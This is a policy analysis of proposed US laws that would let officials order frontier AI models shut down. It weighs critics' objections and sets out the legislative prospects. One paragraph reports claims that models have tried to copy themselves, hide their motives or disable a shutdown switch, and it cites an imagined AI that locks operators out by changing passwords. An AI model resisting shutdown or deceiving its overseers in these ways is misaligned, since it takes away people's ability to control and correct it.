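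In a case like Fable 5, much could depend on the bill's details. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that anyone could get the same help from the open-weight model Kimi K2.7. But the bill separately excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (the bill's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model), so the government could have argued that Kimi's answers shouldn't count.

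### Misuse of the power

Thierer objects to any government kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", especially when the technology carries information, and he raises First Amendment free speech concerns. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared government control over speech. The following January, Egypt's government showed that danger by cutting off most of the country's internet access during mass protests.

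The danger is real, but the Anthropic order shows that American officials can already shut down a model without a law written for the purpose, so it matters whether a bill would restrain them. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order based on that ground. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power without limiting the existing one. Thierer's objection is therefore stronger against the Kill Switch Act, which he was discussing, than against the FRONTIER Act.

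Even the FRONTIER Act's clause could be easy to avoid. Lutnick justified his letter by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future secretary could give the same reason for an order and argue that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover, and when it would be justified. Both bills do name a decision-maker, a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, but neither requires technical experts to agree. The FRONTIER Act creates an under secretary for AI security but expressly lets the secretary overrule that official. This arrangement is a weaker safeguard than the NRC's structure, in which commissioners serve fixed terms. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with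 Anthropic when it sent the June letter, so requiring independent technical agreement would be worth some delay, at least for orders lasting more than a few days.

### Whether a mandatory switch would make AI safer

Thierer also doubts that the government could use the Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to treat the legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, and Newsom argued that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

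This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown requirement alone, but a weaker one against having any requirement, because some companies may not meet even a low standard. A statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The failure at OpenAI in September happened just after the company had spent weeks strengthening its controls.

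A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor notes that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has locked out the people trying to stop it by changing the passwords on its servers. Under the Kill Switch Act, interference with a shutdown is grounds for an order, but the order would go to the company that had just lost control of the model. The bill gives the secretary no clear power over the data centre's landlord or utility.

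Other critics fear that hackers would take over the switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the chip's keys so it could unscramble private calls. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in the design. The comparison is imperfect because the Kill Switch Act would not give the government any keys. Anthropic could already cut off all its users within hours, as could any company that runs a model on its own servers. Regulations that forced companies to add remote controls to systems inside power stations or hospitals would create a larger risk.

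### Competition with China

Thierer points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems and argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. He cites commercial drones, where the United States required years of approvals and China, with looser rules, came to dominate the market.

The drone example is a better argument against requiring prior permission than against an emergency power. Neither bill would make a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model, and an order would normally affect one company's model for a limited time. China also requires its own companies to register public chatbots and can suspend them. But an open-ended order could do lasting damage to a developer if its customers moved to a foreign competitor, which is another reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates.

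Supporters argue that shutdown controls would help developers commercially rather than hurt them. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, in the statement from Lieu's office. He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers their competitors can't. He may be right about a switch the developer controls, but customers might be warier of one the government can use, because they could lose a service they depend on for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Legion LegalTech sued over the June order after losing a service this way.

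### Prospects for new laws

Neither bill had passed when the House began its election break in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI legislation could not be rushed, and that President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

WLRN also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. The act could help officials find the company responsible for an agent, which was the main difficulty in July, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the agent.

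In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

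Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A shutdown law before 2029 will probably need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes, so losing Obernolte's support is a considerable risk.

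States could act sooner. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives officials no power to order a shutdown. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown capabilities, so California might still be able to revive SB 1047's requirement for them. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

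The British government introduced a cybersecurity bill in November 2025 that treated large data centres as essential services. It would have let a minister give instructions to regulated companies if a threat to their computer systems endangered national security. This wording fits an attack on a data centre better than it fits an AI agent that is running normally inside one and attacking somebody else.
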